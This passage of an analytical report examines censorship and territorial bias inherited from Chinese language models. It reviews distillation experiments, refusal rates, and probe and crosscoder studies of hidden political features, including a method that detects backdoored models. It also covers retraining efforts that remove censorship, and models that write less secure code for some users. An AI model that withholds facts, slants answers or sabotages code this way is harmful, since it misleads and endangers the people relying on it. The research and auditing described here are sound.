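Qwen 2.5 32B, a model of the same size from the same company, refused or hedged on 44.7% of the questions in the Japanese study. Much of the difference from QwQ's 0.13% probably comes from the questions, which were in Chinese and often asked for help with disinformation. The two models also had different chat training. A ministry therefore can't apply one study's figure for "Qwen" to whichever checkpoint it has downloaded. Makers also change their models between versions. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship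 system* (2025) cites the researcher Alex Colville, who found signs that censorship in R1 had tightened within four months.

Distillation passed on little censorship here because the training answers apparently contained little. Naseh and colleagues showed how easily that could change by retraining Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers in the mix, the model censored its replies to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5% and also began to censor other Chinese subjects. When the researchers replaced the official statements in the ten answers with a fixed refusal, the figure was 98.5%. The model's scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal the change.

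The experiment is relevant to any project that trains on data written by a Chinese model, even if the project's base model is American. The Jais 3 team used GLM-5 and Qwen to write training data, and the Fanar team used Qwen. But the experiment's 30 censored examples made up about 3% of its training set, whereas Fanar's fine-tuning set had nearly four million examples. It is unclear whether 30 censored answers would have any effect among four million, but builders can guard against this by searching their synthetic data for China's official phrases before training on it.

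The censorship does not seem to affect every use of the weights. When Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, they found no sign of censorship. A chatbot that summarizes retrieved documents may therefore give fuller answers than one that puts the question directly to the model.

The effects can also extend to non-political tasks such as coding. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. When the prompt added that the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to 50% for the same programming task. A government agency in Asia might include such details in its prompts without considering them political.

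### Requests about a country's own politics

Citizens will probably ask a national model about their own government more often than about China's. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as stating an opinion or organizing a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

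| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B together | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

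The middle column, which covers lawful political requests unrelated to China, matters most to a ministry outside China. The Chinese models refused about a quarter of these requests, while the American models refused none. A citizen who asks a model derived from a Chinese one for help with a petition against a new road might therefore be refused, even though the ministry wanted no such restriction.

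The Chinese models also refuse some requests that support the government. Across all three settings, they refused 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government. For anti-government requests, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. The models seem to be more sensitive to organizing than to criticism, which matches research on how China censors social media. Liu and colleagues link this sensitivity to the regime's fear of collective action, though they can't show which stage of training produced it.

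These figures don't directly measure what a derivative model inherits. The researchers accessed the four Chinese models as finished systems and counted blocks by the company's content filter as refusals. The last row of the table comes closest to testing downloadable weights, and its gap between China and the foreign democracy is 14.6 points instead of 62. That row combines an American model, Llama, with a Chinese one, Qwen. If Llama had treated both settings alike, Qwen's own gap would be about 29 points, but the American models in the second row didn't treat them alike, so Llama may not have either.

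The four Chinese models withheld help less openly in Chinese. They deflected 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it was little use. The gap in outright refusals between China and the foreign democracy was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Ito and Takaguchi also asked their questions in Chinese, so their phrase list probably missed deflections too.

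### National models with Chinese roots

Few people have tested finished national models with these questions. The best documented case is NurAI, which the Malaysian company Zetrix built on a DeepSeek model with help from a team that DeepSeek sent. The government of the Chinese region of Guangxi brought the two companies together, according to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. Zetrix presents NurAI as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, better suited to Islamic values. When asked in Malay about human rights in Xinjiang, NurAI replied that Beijing considers the allegations of abuse baseless and calls them the "biggest lie of the century". This describes Beijing's position accurately, so whether the answer is slanted depends on whether it also gives the evidence against that position.

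A slanted answer doesn't prove that a model has a Chinese base, either. Osmonbekov reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Kazakhstan has worked more closely with a Chinese partner than most governments have. Its first national model, KazLLM, used Meta's Llama 3.1, according to the state IT company NITEC. The government has since moved its main effort to AlemLLM, as the state news agency Kazinform reports in *KazLLM与AlemLLM*, and won't disclose what either model cost. The technology park Astana Hub released AlemLLM in August 2025 with 247 billion weights, 22 billion of them active for each token. In the model's documentation, Astana Hub credits the Beijing startup 01.AI with technical support but doesn't name a base model.

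Accounts of the model's origin differ. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, says both companies built it. According to El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025), its makers created it on the "YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit by 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee. That name is almost certainly a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's closed model.

Yi-Lightning is the more likely base. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, far too many for AlemLLM to be a simple retraining of either. DeepSeek's models could still have contributed in another way, such as by writing some of the training data. In Astana Hub's own tests, AlemLLM averaged 82.6% in Kazakh and Yi-Lightning 81.2%, so if Yi-Lightning is the base, the adaptation barely raised its Kazakh score.

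The Kazakh government already uses AlemLLM. Kazpravda.kz reports more than 480,000 requests and 42 applications in development, including a legal adviser, a consular assistant and an adviser on taxes and procurement. The national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has used the model to make a "digital member" of its board of directors. AlemLLM runs on a state supercomputer with no internet connection, which keeps Kazakh data in the country but doesn't change what the model learned in China.

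An article by the Kazakh outlet El.kz (2026) warns more generally that a model trained abroad on foreign data may spread foreign values and interpretations of history. It uses ChatGPT as its example and presents AlemLLM as part of Kazakhstan's existing domestic AI.

The published tests don't show whether AlemLLM has inherited any censorship. Astana Hub's six benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. *Qorǵau*, a safety test in Kazakh and Russian with questions specific to Kazakhstan, compared twelve models, including the smaller KazLLM, but it predates AlemLLM. The question matters in Kazakhstan because the country borders Xinjiang and has close ties to the ethnic Kazakhs who live there.

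An outsider could run the missing test, because Astana Hub lets people who give their contact details download the weights. The test would require a machine that can hold about 500 gigabytes of weights, and a set of requests in Kazakh and Russian that differ only in whether the petition is in Almaty, Ottawa or Ürümqi.

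## Where the censorship sits in the weights, and attempts to remove it

If someone ran that test on AlemLLM and found inherited censorship, the model's builders would need to know how hard it is to remove. That depends on whether the censored facts were in the training text. For example, the text may have included accounts of soldiers killing hundreds of people in Beijing in June 1989, with later training teaching the model to withhold them from users. A modest amount of retraining could then be enough to remove the censorship. But if the original developer kept those accounts out of the training text, the builders would have to train the model on the facts themselves.

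Nous Research, a Texas laboratory that retrained a Qwen model in November 2026, believes the censorship is shallow. "It is applied late, it is applied thin," the company wrote, adding that about fifty million tokens of retraining remove it "without disturbing anything underneath", according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. These are independent claims about when the censorship enters, how much training overrides it and whether it is separable from the model's knowledge.

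### Comparing a model before and after chat training

The most direct way to find out when a model becomes censored is to test its pretrained and instruct checkpoints on the same events. A refusal that appears only in the instruct checkpoint must come from post-training. To test the pretrained checkpoint, a researcher might have it continue the opening of an encyclopedia article on the 1989 protests. If the continuation repeats the official account, the pretraining text is the likely cause.

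Some slant almost certainly enters this early, given how much state-scripted text Waight and colleagues found in a public training collection. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports their argument that a chatbot "severs information and opinion from their source". Unlike readers of a Party newspaper, a chatbot's users don't know who published what they're reading. Training a model to stop refusing questions wouldn't necessarily change the slant it had absorbed from thousands of articles. Nous's claim that censorship comes late is therefore more plausible for refusals than for slant.

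*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that there is no neutral model underneath a removable filter, because post-training changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge and skills. This is right about the weights, but a change spread across all of them can still be easy to reverse. A chat vector copies the change made by post-training, most of which teaches the model to hold a conversation. How easily developers can undo the censorship depends on whether they can alter the part of the change that causes it without damaging the rest. Researchers look for clues to this in the model's internal activity.

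### Separating knowledge from censorship

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces several thousand numbers that represent the text so far. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied these numbers in nine models, eight of them Chinese. He first trained a probe, a simple program that learns to tell from the numbers whether a prompt is politically sensitive in China.

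The probe classified its training prompts perfectly in every model and at every layer Frank examined, but this does not show that he had found a built-in censor. Another probe distinguished food from technology just as well, and a probe could even fit labels he had assigned at random. He had only 48 prompts, and one of the Qwen models represented each with 4,096 numbers, so a probe could always find some pattern that matched the labels.

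Frank then trained the probe on five sensitive subjects and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% across models. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which wasn't built to satisfy Chinese regulators, scored 98%. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model censors a subject, only that it recognizes the subject as sensitive.

To find out whether the models contained the censored facts, Frank calculated the average difference in internal activity between sensitive prompts and matching ordinary ones, then removed this signal while four of the models were answering. Three then gave accurate answers, so their weights must have contained the facts. The fourth replaced the censored events with wrong ones, inventing material in 72% of cases. Removing unrelated signals, such as the one for formality, didn't lift the censorship.

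Frank concludes that the models know the facts and have learned a policy about when to state them. The evidence for this is good for the Tiananmen killings, which web pages in many languages describe, but an obscure arrest in Xinjiang may be missing from the weights altogether. Frank attributes the fourth model's errors to an overlap between its factual knowledge and its censorship, though a model that lacked the facts could make similar mistakes. The experiment also covered only three Chinese models, since Phi-4-mini was one of the four, and none had more than ten billion weights.

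Removing political censorship could also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Frank compared the political signal with the one for harmful requests, using a cosine that is 0 for unrelated signals and 1 for identical ones. The cosine was about 0.05 in models from three laboratories, so removing their political censorship may not affect safety much. In a fourth laboratory's model it reached 0.93 in the early layers, which makes a clean separation much less likely. The political signal from one model was also meaningless in another, so a ministry that had removed the censorship from a Qwen model couldn't simply apply the same correction to a DeepSeek model.

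### Finding features that only one model has

Frank knew what he was looking for, but a crosscoder can find differences between two models that nobody has specified in advance. It breaks the models' internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can often match to a subject or a behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model and let the two share the rest. In simplified form, their crosscoder learns to reconstruct the models' activity as

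$$h^A \approx \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad h^B \approx \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

$h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activity on the same text, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the pattern it stands for in each model. $S$ contains the shared features, while $A$ and $B$ contain those reserved for the first and second model. A feature in $A$ can't help reconstruct the second model's activity, so it tends to capture something peculiar to the first.

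They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 100 million matched samples of activity from web pages and chats. One feature found only in Qwen corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. By strengthening or weakening it, the researchers could turn censorship and pro-government answers on and off. A feature found only in Llama corresponded to American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made Llama assert that the United States is superior. (Weakening it had no effect they could interpret.)

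A single feature with this much influence suggests that part of Qwen's political behaviour is fairly compact. The comparison can't show at what stage of Alibaba's training the feature formed, because both models had already finished chat training. A crosscoder trained on Qwen's own pretrained and instruct checkpoints would test this more directly.

The researchers found a similar feature in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had retrained. The censorship in that version may have survived from Alibaba's training, or it may have come from DeepSeek's R1, which supplied the new training answers. "Only in Qwen" here means in Qwen but not in Llama. Another Chinese model, or even a French one, might contain much the same feature.

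### Searching for topics nobody has listed

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by making an imperfect copy of the suspect model. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary chat prompts. The training lowers

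$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\| h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $x$ is a prompt and $\ell$ is a layer. People asking how to bake a cake seldom trigger political censorship, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning to censor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for the subjects on which their activity differs most.

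The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts that Anthropic's Claude had written to cover everyday requests, including a few groups they had specified because they were close to known hidden behaviours. For Qwen 2.5, two groups were relevant to censorship. The researchers scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the relevant groups came first. Qwen's ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. These scores imply that one relevant group was among the ten most suspicious and the other was much further down, so an auditor who read the top ten would have had a useful lead but not a list of everything Qwen censors. A second way of measuring the difference in activity gave a score of only 0.30.

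A subject can also stand out because the ordinary chats rarely mentioned it. The researchers therefore tested all the suspect models, including backdoored versions of Llama 2, on the same 518 groups to see whether a subject was unusual for one model or for many.

The result doesn't show whether any of the censorship predates chat training, because the description of the censorship test calls the tested model just "Qwen2.5-7B", Alibaba's name for the pretrained checkpoint. The researchers write "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" when describing the base of their own test backdoors, so they may have chosen the shorter name deliberately. If so, some of the censorship was present before chat training. The shorter name could equally be shorthand for the chat version.

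### From R1 1776 to Arete-27B

Developers were retraining Chinese models to answer political questions well before researchers had examined the models' internals. Willison (2024) noted on his blog that a tester named Leonard had found little or no Chinese censorship in Dolphin versions of Qwen 2. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored.

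Rager and colleagues later searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for forbidden topics. The model appeared uncensored at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Party's positions. Compression saves memory by rounding weights to a limited set of values. Suppose the allowed values are multiples of 0.05, and retraining moved a weight from 0.512 to 0.518. Both round to 0.50, so compression erases the change. Many such losses could bring back the old behaviour, although other explanations are possible. A ministry short of chips may well run a compressed model, so it should test the compressed copy.

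Two recent removals started from Qwen:

| | Hirundo's edited Qwen | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hirundo, an Israeli security startup | Nous Research |
| Method | Edited the weights | Retrained Qwen3.8-27B on 52.8 million tokens |
| Test | 500 prompts on 15 topics | 803 prompts in seven categories |
| Problem answers before | 89.8% | 22% |
| Problem answers after | 2.8% | 1% |

Hirundo's figures, which its chief executive gave to CBS News for *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, count censorship, official framing and political bias on sensitive prompts. CBS found some of the same behaviour in the original model, which said there were no forced labour camps for Uyghurs and answered a factual question about Winnie the Pooh with a warning to use respectful language. (Critics of Xi Jinping have compared him to the bear.)

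Nous used a broader test that also covered subjects such as education and the environment, according to *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian-language report on the project. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 22% and 89.8%, so the figures don't show that one removal was more thorough than the other.

Retraining Arete certainly took little compute. Nous went through its data twice, which comes to about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule. Fanar's continued pretraining took nearly 1,600 times as many. At the speed Fanar's team achieved, a single chip could retrain Arete in about two days, though writing the training answers and testing the result would add to that.

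In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested whether censorship would pass from DeepSeek V4 Flash to a new model trained on its answers. One worry was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even when those answers don't mention the trait. CTGT gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention China, and had AI models from four companies judge the answers.

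*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model didn't follow the original's censorship. The DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one described "internment-type facilities". This shows that censorship doesn't always spread through training data, but CTGT didn't remove censorship from existing weights. CTGT designed the new model for financial work, so most of the training answers may have had little to do with Chinese politics. But Naseh and colleagues showed that just ten censored answers among a thousand could be enough to teach a model to censor.

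### How much the removals prove

The firms' results support Nous's claim that overriding the censorship takes little training. On 803 prompts, propaganda-like answers fell from 22% to 1%, or from about 177 to 8. Frank's experiment also suggests that some Chinese models store facts that their answers leave out.

Nous's accuracy score fits the claim less well. Arete's propaganda nearly disappeared, but its factual accuracy rose only moderately, from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. If the censorship were a thin layer over an accurate model, removing it should have raised accuracy more. Perhaps a model of this size makes many mistakes on any political subject, or perhaps some of the facts were never in the weights. Measuring the original Qwen's accuracy on matched questions about other countries would help distinguish between these explanations.

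Hirundo's chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS that unwanted behaviour is hard to locate because everything in a model is entangled with much else. His company sells a difficult procedure and Nous is promoting an easy one, so both have an interest in how the problem is described. Both companies also measured their own success. Hirundo reports that its model's general abilities survived "at-large", and Nous reports that Arete carries out tasks as well as before. An outside laboratory could check these claims with its own questions and a blind comparison of the original and modified models.

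Human graders would be preferable to AI judges, because Frank found that AI judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as people did. That could make a model look more censored than it is, before and after an attempt to remove the censorship. Small tests can also mislead. With eight prompts per condition, Frank seemed to find special treatment of Chinese subjects in many models, but with 32 prompts the pattern remained in only a few, all from Chinese companies.

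Removing censorship can also stop a model's refusals but leave the slant in its answers. Across three generations of one model family, which must be Qwen because no other family in Frank's list has three, refusals fell from 25% to none while the slant rose to the top of his scale. A ministry that counted only refusals would have thought Alibaba had removed the censorship itself. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, an online analysis of the newest generation by s314, likewise describes denial and propaganda as trained templates.

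Omissions are the hardest thing to measure in an answer. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes how researchers prompted Qwen3 to write out the rules behind an answer. The model listed instructions to keep the answer positive, concentrate on China's achievements and avoid critical statements. It may have made up the list after the fact, but an answer that followed those rules could omit the massacre without saying anything false.

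A test that looks for propaganda could easily miss omissions. Suppose a complete answer about the Hong Kong protests needs ten facts. The original model gives two of them and an official slogan, while the retrained model gives three and no slogan. The propaganda score falls to zero, but seven facts are still missing. To measure omission, testers must first list the facts, which is slow and possible only for subjects they know about.

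That favours famous subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. AI developers in Kazakhstan might care more about the detention of ethnic Kazakhs in Xinjiang, which an American company could easily leave out of its training data and its test. The methods that search a model's internal activity could help find such gaps, especially if auditors ran them on a model after the removal.

Political training may also affect the code a model writes, as in CrowdStrike's test of R1. According to CBS, the consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that Qwen's code had 130% more security flaws when the model was told the code was for the US government. A model with its censorship removed could score perfectly on political questions and still have this fault. Albergotti points out that if developers can easily remove censorship, they can easily remove other restrictions. A national model's own safeguards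 would be just as easy to remove once anyone could download its weights.

### What replaces Beijing's view

Nous says it retrained Qwen "to reinforce Western values", and Luria describes his company's aim as "realigning the model to Western standards". Neither company claims to have made the model neutral. Their customers may want a Western-aligned model, but a ministry in Cairo or Astana may not.

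Part of the change corrects factual answers, such as whether soldiers shot protesters in Beijing, and any country could use that correction. But the seven categories in Nous's test also include free markets and ideology. Whether the state should own the railways has no factual answer, so switching a model from favouring state ownership to favouring private ownership only replaces one view with another.

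Nous also used another developer's model for the retraining, the open-weight Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, so Inkling's opinions may have influenced the result. Nous had first considered Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia, also an American company, but rejected it as too steeped in Chinese values. Nous suspects that Nvidia trained it on answers from Chinese models, but admits it doesn't know. If so, Chinese positions spread through training data, which CTGT didn't find in its experiment. Both could be true, because a general-purpose model probably learns from many more political answers than one designed for finance.

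A national builder could take the cheap part of Nous's approach and retrain Qwen on locally written answers. This would avoid substituting American views, but the ministry would have to decide what counts as a fair answer on each subject. Nous wrote, "The values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away," and this is equally true for a government that wants a frank chatbot and for one that wants a chatbot to shield its own president from criticism.

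One way to test for fairness is to ask about similar acts by different governments. Frank paired the Tiananmen killings with those at Kent State University, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970, and the camps in Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 of his paired prompts neutrally, so a model can pass this test. If Arete described Xinjiang bluntly but was vague about the American camps, Nous would have replaced Beijing's bias with Washington's. A ministry could add pairs from its own country's past, including events its officials would rather the chatbot didn't discuss.

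## Territorial claims and foreign policy positions

A government usually has one official position on who owns a disputed island, even when its citizens disagree about values such as how a daughter should treat her parents. Suppose a Philippine ministry builds its chatbot on Qwen, and a student asks who owns the Spratly Islands, which China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim. The Philippine government has a simple answer, but the base model may have learned China's. There is little room for compromise because the countries' claims contradict each other, whereas a person can accept that another culture has different wedding customs.

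The chatbot can fail in three ways:

- **It can state the rival's claim.** DeepSeek's chatbot answered a question about Taiwan with "We resolutely oppose any form of Taiwan independence", and explained that "we" meant the Chinese government and people, according to The Diplomat's *The DeepSeek Doctrine* (2025).
- **It can refuse to answer.** This leaves users without their own government's position.
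- **It can answer differently by language.** In one test, GPT-4 gave Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. A ministry that tests its chatbot in only one language won't see this.

### Ten questions about Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in February 2026, in Traditional Chinese and in English. The questions included whether Taiwan is a country, who governs it and when its National Day falls. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and used none of the listed phrases that Ko associates with Beijing.

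| Model | Maker's country | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
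| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |

All six Chinese models failed, but so did nine of the eleven American and French ones, because a model had to pass every question in both languages. Llama 3.3 failed despite scoring nine out of ten in each language. The scores are more informative than the pass-or-fail results. Five of the Chinese models scored much lower than nearly all the American ones, while the sixth, MiniMax, matched Grok and beat Mistral.

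Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 both scored zero. R1 repeated Beijing's position even in its reasoning. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in some answers, and for other questions Alibaba's server returned an error. A ministry that runs downloaded weights would avoid the server's filter, but Qwen 2.5 72B, which anyone can download, passed only two or three questions.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring treats Taipei's position as correct. The model is first asked to introduce Taiwan "as a country", which assumes the answer to the second question. "One China principle" is on the list of forbidden phrases, so under the written rule an answer would fail for explaining that Beijing asserts this principle and Taipei rejects it. Some of the Western models' failed answers in Chinese attributed Beijing's view to Beijing. This scoring suits a Taiwanese ministry that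 wants its chatbot to give Taipei's view, but it can't distinguish a biased answer from an even-handed one. A government that recognizes Beijing's claim would need different scoring criteria.

Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in 60% of replies to prompts about pro-Beijing falsehoods. They cite the assertion that "Taiwan is a part of China" as an example.

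With only ten questions, a single answer changes a score by ten points. Ko says that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but the results table shows a difference for only 12. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046). Four of its answers passed in Chinese and failed in English, and none did the reverse. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so an exact version of the test gives p = 0.125.

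DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi scored lower in English, which Ko suggests is because Chinese companies deliberately tuned their models' English answers to spread propaganda abroad. For Qwen and Kimi, the difference was one question. A larger comparison by CEIAS found the opposite pattern, with significant Communist Party framing in 24% of Chinese models' answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

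### Measuring changes between languages

The earlier method for measuring these shifts is BorderLines, a dataset that Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It covers 251 territories and has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. The researchers ask who owns each territory in every claimant's language and in English. Where one country controls the territory, they compare the answers with that country's name. Their measure of bias is

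$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Con} - \text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

where Con is the share of answers that name the controlling country when the question is in that country's language, and Non is the share when the question is in another claimant's language. A model that ignored the language would score zero.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Con | Non | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
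| Answer "as a UN peacekeeper" | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the average bias but had opposite effects on individual disputes. It made GPT-4 assign Crimea to Ukraine in both languages, but it split the answers on Taiwan and the Golan Heights. GPT-4 had assigned Taiwan to the Republic of China, the government in Taipei, in both Chinese scripts. With the instruction, it assigned Taiwan to Beijing in the simplified script used on the mainland and to Taipei in the traditional one. The answer on the Golan Heights, previously the same in both languages, became Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic. A ministry that adopted such a prompt because of its average score could get a worse answer about its own border.

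Models newer than GPT-4 also change their answers with the language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Half the statements favoured Russia and half favoured Ukraine, and their subjects included Crimea, sanctions and NATO. The balance of a model's answers is its average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus its average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, from −100 to 100.

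The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts, with a balance of −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. In countries whose languages drew more Russia-leaning answers, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). These countries also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

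Part of this pattern may come from poor language skills. The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. A model with poor Sango would rate opposing statements more alike, which moves the balance towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. Poor language skills can't easily explain the gap of 25.5 points between Ukrainian and Russian, since models have plenty of Russian text to learn from. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages entered the training data, but didn't trace any messages to it.

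These results suggest that adding local text would help least in the languages where the problem is greatest. A Ukrainian ministry would add mostly Ukrainian text to its base model, but answers in Ukrainian already favour Kyiv most. Citizens who ask in Russian would get more Russia-leaning answers, and in Waight and colleagues' experiment, a shift learned in one language was weaker in others.

Some topics can also prompt a model to give a foreign position even when the country asking has no dispute with the base model's maker. CEIAS found that on politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of how friendly the country in question was with China. A ministry that builds on such a model should therefore test it with questions about the country's alliances and United Nations votes as well as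 its borders.

### Taiwanese models on relations with China

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, describes a shortage of datasets for checking whether national models fit their users' societies. Ko's benchmark included no Taiwanese model, but an earlier study did, Lin and Fan's *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models* (2024). Lin and Fan asked eight small models to agree or disagree with twenty statements about China and its relations with Taiwan.

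One of them was TAIDE, which Taiwan's National Institute of Applied Research launched in June 2023. AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* (2025) presents it as an alternative to Chinese chatbots. The table shows how many of the twenty answers matched Beijing's official position:

| Model | Developer's country | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
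|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE 7B | Taiwan | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Breeze 7B | Taiwan | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan 8B | Taiwan | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-4 9B | China | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | China | 11 | 15 | 9 |

TAIDE sided with Beijing in 28 of 60 answers, more often than the other two Taiwanese models or the unadapted Llama. That rate is close to what random guessing would produce, and TAIDE had also returned blank answers in English until the researchers shortened the prompt. It may therefore not have understood the task, so the result is weak evidence that it had learned Beijing's view. Still, training on Taiwanese text had not made it give Taipei's position reliably.

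GLM-4 and Qwen2 matched Beijing's positions most often in Simplified Chinese and least often in English, which is further evidence against Ko's theory about English. A ministry in Taipei that tested GLM-4 only in Traditional Chinese would have missed a third of the pro-Beijing answers that appeared in Simplified Chinese.

### Korean and Japanese models on disputed islands

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested a Korean model, Bllossom 8B, and a Japanese one, Rakuten 7B, on two island disputes. South Korea and Japan both claim the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Japan and China both claim the Senkaku Islands, which China calls Diaoyu. The researchers asked about each dispute in four languages and four formats: an open question, a judgement as a historian, a true-or-false statement and a choice between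 the two countries. Each model gave 16 answers per dispute, which people then labelled:

| Model | Dokdo: Korea's claim | Dokdo: Japan's claim | Senkakus: China's claim | Senkakus: Japan's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom 8B (South Korea) | 12 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Rakuten 7B (Japan) | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B (China) | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B (United States) | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (United States) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

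The Japanese model never stated Japan's claim to Takeshima. Even when asked in Japanese, it gave Korea's claim twice and no clear answer twice. Kim and Kim's table of responses contradicts their description of its answers as split between the two countries. Bllossom usually gave Korea's position, but when asked in Japanese, it supported Japan in the true-or-false format and Korea in the forced-choice format.

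Korean training can't fully explain the models' preference for Korea's claim, because the American and Chinese models shared it. South Korea controls the islets, so documents from many countries may treat them as Korean. But Japan controls the Senkakus, and the models didn't consistently favour Japan in that dispute.

Language had a larger effect on the Senkaku answers than the maker's country did. Across the five models, ten of the twenty answers in Chinese supported China and five supported Japan. In English, one supported China and eleven supported Japan. Each answer comes from a single attempt, so the difference strongly suggests an effect of language but does not measure it precisely.

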